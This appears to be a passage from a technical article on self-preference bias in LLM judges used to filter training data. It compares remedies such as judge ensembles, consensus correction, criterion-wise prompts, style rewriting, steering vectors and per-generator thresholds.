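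The low philautia scores are also less impressive than they look, because an average of several judges will nearly always be close to the other judges. InternVL's score for its own captions was 3.03, which means that the other 11 judges averaged −0.275 on them. A plain average of InternVL and four typical judges would therefore score about

(3.03 − 4 × 0.275) ÷ 5 = 0.39

Pomms scored 0.34 on InternVL's captions. A team without thousands of human ratings could probably get most of this reduction by weighting every judge equally.

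Averaging judges' scores doesn't help human writing much if every judge on the panel also wrote some of the candidates. With five judges, each model's text still gets a fifth of its self-preference bonus, while human text gets none. If all the judges overrate machine-written captions equally, every philautia score stays the same.

Running several judges multiplies the compute needed. Koyama's team plans to train one small model to reproduce the ensemble's scores. This model would take little compute to run, but it would also copy whatever bias the ensemble still has. For text, Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions.

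### Why consensus can't remove a shared bias

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct each judge separately. They had ten models judge one another's answers, and used each judge's verdicts to give every model an Elo rating, as in chess. A small neural network then adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. They trained the network, without human labels, to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

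On 100 new questions with human labels, the correction reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4%. The average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above what the other judges gave them, and afterwards they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

However, a plain average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. A team that can run all ten judges would do better to use the average.

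Judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. When the researchers removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the spread between judges shrank slightly more, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its value before any correction.

The paper's simplified model of the process explains what consensus can and can't do:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias of all judges

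Here α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a stronger pull towards the consensus. In an invented example, three judges have biases of +20, 0 and −20 points towards some kind of text. With α = 0.5, their biases shrink to +10, 0 and −10. But if the biases are +30, +20 and +10, they become +25, +20 and +15. The judges agree more closely, but their average bias is still 20 points, because the formula leaves the average unchanged for any α.

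Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Their experiment couldn't reveal a preference for model text over human text, since models wrote all the answers.

### Judging one quality at a time

Changing the judge's instructions is cheaper than adding judges. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared its own output directly with another model's than when it scored outputs individually. A filter that uses direct comparisons could therefore reduce the bias by scoring each output individually instead.

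Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias within comparisons. Their prompt tells the judge to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before it picks a winner. The idea is that a single attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, should influence five narrow judgments less than one broad one.

They report that β, their measure of self-preference bias, fell by 31.5% on average. This average covers only four of the 20 models, all with a strong positive bias: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. LongCat's β fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so β for the other three must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the 31.5%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing was less reliable, and sometimes raised β slightly.

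It's unclear why the new prompt worked. The paper describes a majority vote over five separate choices, but the printed prompt has the judge output only a single letter, so there are no separate choices to count.

The judges may also have become less consistent instead of less biased. If the number of choices that stay the same when the answers are swapped fell by 30% in all pairs, β would fall by 30% even if the judge's preferences hadn't changed. Yang's team reports that accuracy on easy pairs remained comparable, but gives no figures. Even if that accuracy didn't change, the judges could have become less consistent on harder pairs, because position has more influence when two answers are close in quality.

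An operator can still try the idea with little effort by having the judge score accuracy and clarity separately, then comparing each score with human ratings for each generator. If the judge overrates the clarity of its own text but not the accuracy, the operator can give clarity less weight.

### Rewriting every text in one style

Zhou and colleagues treat a judge's verdict as depending on the response's quality and on attributes irrelevant to the task, such as tone or formatting. A judge is biased if its verdict changes when only the irrelevant attributes change. Rewriting all the candidates in one style before scoring should give them the same irrelevant attributes. In the experiments described earlier, this rewriting cut the measured bias by about half in the better cases.

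It is hard to rewrite a caption in a different style without changing its quality. A model might turn "red car, maybe a Fiat, outside the bakery" into "A red Fiat is parked outside a bakery", which drops the writer's doubt and is false if the car is a Renault. The model can also correct a mistake in the caption. The judge then approves the corrected text, and the filter puts the original, with the mistake, into the training data.

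For web pages, style is often part of what the filter should assess. FineWeb-Edu's rubric includes how well organised a page is, and rewriting removes the difference between organised and messy pages. A team that trains on the rewritten pages avoids scoring one version and training on another, but it is then producing synthetic data as well as filtering.

A team can measure how much information the rewriting destroys by inserting known errors into a few hundred texts, rewriting the texts and counting the errors that remain. The rewriting model should be unrelated to the generators, because otherwise it will change its own family's texts least, and those texts will lose the least information.

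Rewriting takes a lot of compute, since a model has to regenerate every text. With web text, a team could rewrite only the sample that trains the classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, that would have meant rewriting 460,000 pages instead of 15 trillion tokens. The classifier would read the original page and learn to predict the score that the judge gave the rewritten version. None of the rewriting experiments described earlier tested this.

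### Changing the judge's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations while the model runs. This can change the model's behaviour without retraining it.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors to reduce self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models supplied the gold judgments. The researchers computed one kind of vector by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. They optimised another kind to make the judge's biased choices less likely. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on the panel's verdicts.

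The table shows how many of the judge's verdicts each method reversed when the prompt did not reveal who wrote the summaries. A good method would reverse all the verdicts in the second column and none in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
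| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is less impressive than it seems, because a rule that always picked GPT-3.5's summary would reverse all the unjustified choices, but also all the justified ones. The averaged vector comes close to this rule. The optimised vector reversed about half of the verdicts that had been correct, about as many as choosing at random would reverse.

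People checked 283 of the panel's decisions, and the agreement rates for each group imply that unjustified self-choices made up 11% to 22% of them. By a rough calculation, if the full dataset has a similar mix, the optimised vector would reduce the share of verdicts that match the panel from between 78% and 89% to about 60%. Fine-tuning would leave it at 83% to 85%.

A more serious problem is that people in the human check agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of the decisions where it had called the judge's choice unjustified, compared with 80.2% of all decisions. Many of these choices by the judge may not have needed correcting, and reversing them may have moved the judge away from human preferences more often than towards them.

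For now, steering is a research method and not a practical way to repair a filter. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on judges offered only through an online service. Barzdukas and colleagues report these results for one small judge and one rival. They recommend that future work score summaries individually, which is how most filters work. A vector that pushes the judge towards "the other summary" has no obvious use when there is only one text to score.

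### A separate threshold for each generator

If a judge gives its own text a steady bonus, the team can subtract it. It has people score a random sample from each generator, on the same scale as the judge, and calculates

offset for A = average of (judge's score − human score) for A's texts − the same average for the other texts

It then raises the threshold for A's texts by this amount. A simpler option is a quota, such as keeping the same number of texts from each generator.

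The table compares the two in the opening example, with the same bonus of 0.3 standard deviations for A's own texts. It shows A's share of the kept texts for three possible differences in quality. The figures are calculated assuming that the judge is accurate apart from the bonus.

| True quality of A's texts | Fair share | Biased filter | Equal quota | Threshold 0.3 higher for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
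| 0.5 better than B's | 67% | 76% | 50% | 67% |
| Equal to B's | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 worse than B's | 33% | 43% | 50% | 33% |

An equal quota is correct only when the two generators are equally good. If A is better, the quota overcorrects and throws away texts by A that are better than some it keeps from B. If A is worse, the quota gives it an even larger share than the biased filter did.

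The team could use the human labels to set an unequal quota, such as 67% for A when A's texts are better, but this works only until the pool changes. If A's next batch is only as good as B's, a 67% quota admits too many of A's texts, whereas the higher threshold would lower A's share to the correct 50%.

The team has to remeasure the offset whenever it changes the judge, even to a newer version of the same model, or filters a different kind of text.

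With too few labels, the correction can introduce more error than the bias did. If the judge's and the raters' scores typically differ by 1 standard deviation, 100 labelled texts per generator give the offset a margin of error of 0.28, almost as large as the bonus. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 770 texts per generator. The offset will also be too small if the raters share the judge's preferences.

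Changing the threshold doesn't change how the judge ranks A's own texts. If the judge gives its highest scores to some of its own wrong answers, raising the threshold will remove good answers and keep those wrong ones. A program that checks the answers, or a judge that doesn't make the same mistakes, would help more.

The method also requires the team to know who wrote each text, which is rarely possible for web pages. The archive date can serve as a rough substitute, because people wrote most of the pages archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A team can reserve part of its data for these older pages and select them without the judge, for example with simple rules against spam and duplicates. That part of the data won't include human writing about anything more recent.

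### Which remedies to use

The choice of filter depends mainly on whether the team knows who wrote each text and whether it can check the content without relying on a judge.

| Data | Start with | If a human check still finds bias | Bias likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text by unknown authors | A capable judge that scores pages individually, a lenient threshold and a reserved share of pages from before late 2022 | Try rewriting the sample that trains the classifier | A preference for model-written text among newer pages |
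| Synthetic text by known generators | A program that checks the answers, or a judge unrelated to the generators where no such program exists | Set a separate threshold for each generator | Mistakes that the judge can't recognise |
| Recaptioned images | A filter whose language model and image encoder both differ from the captioner's, while keeping web text that passes by itself | Average the scores of about three unrelated judges, then set separate thresholds for web text and model captions | Misreadings and tastes that all the judges share |
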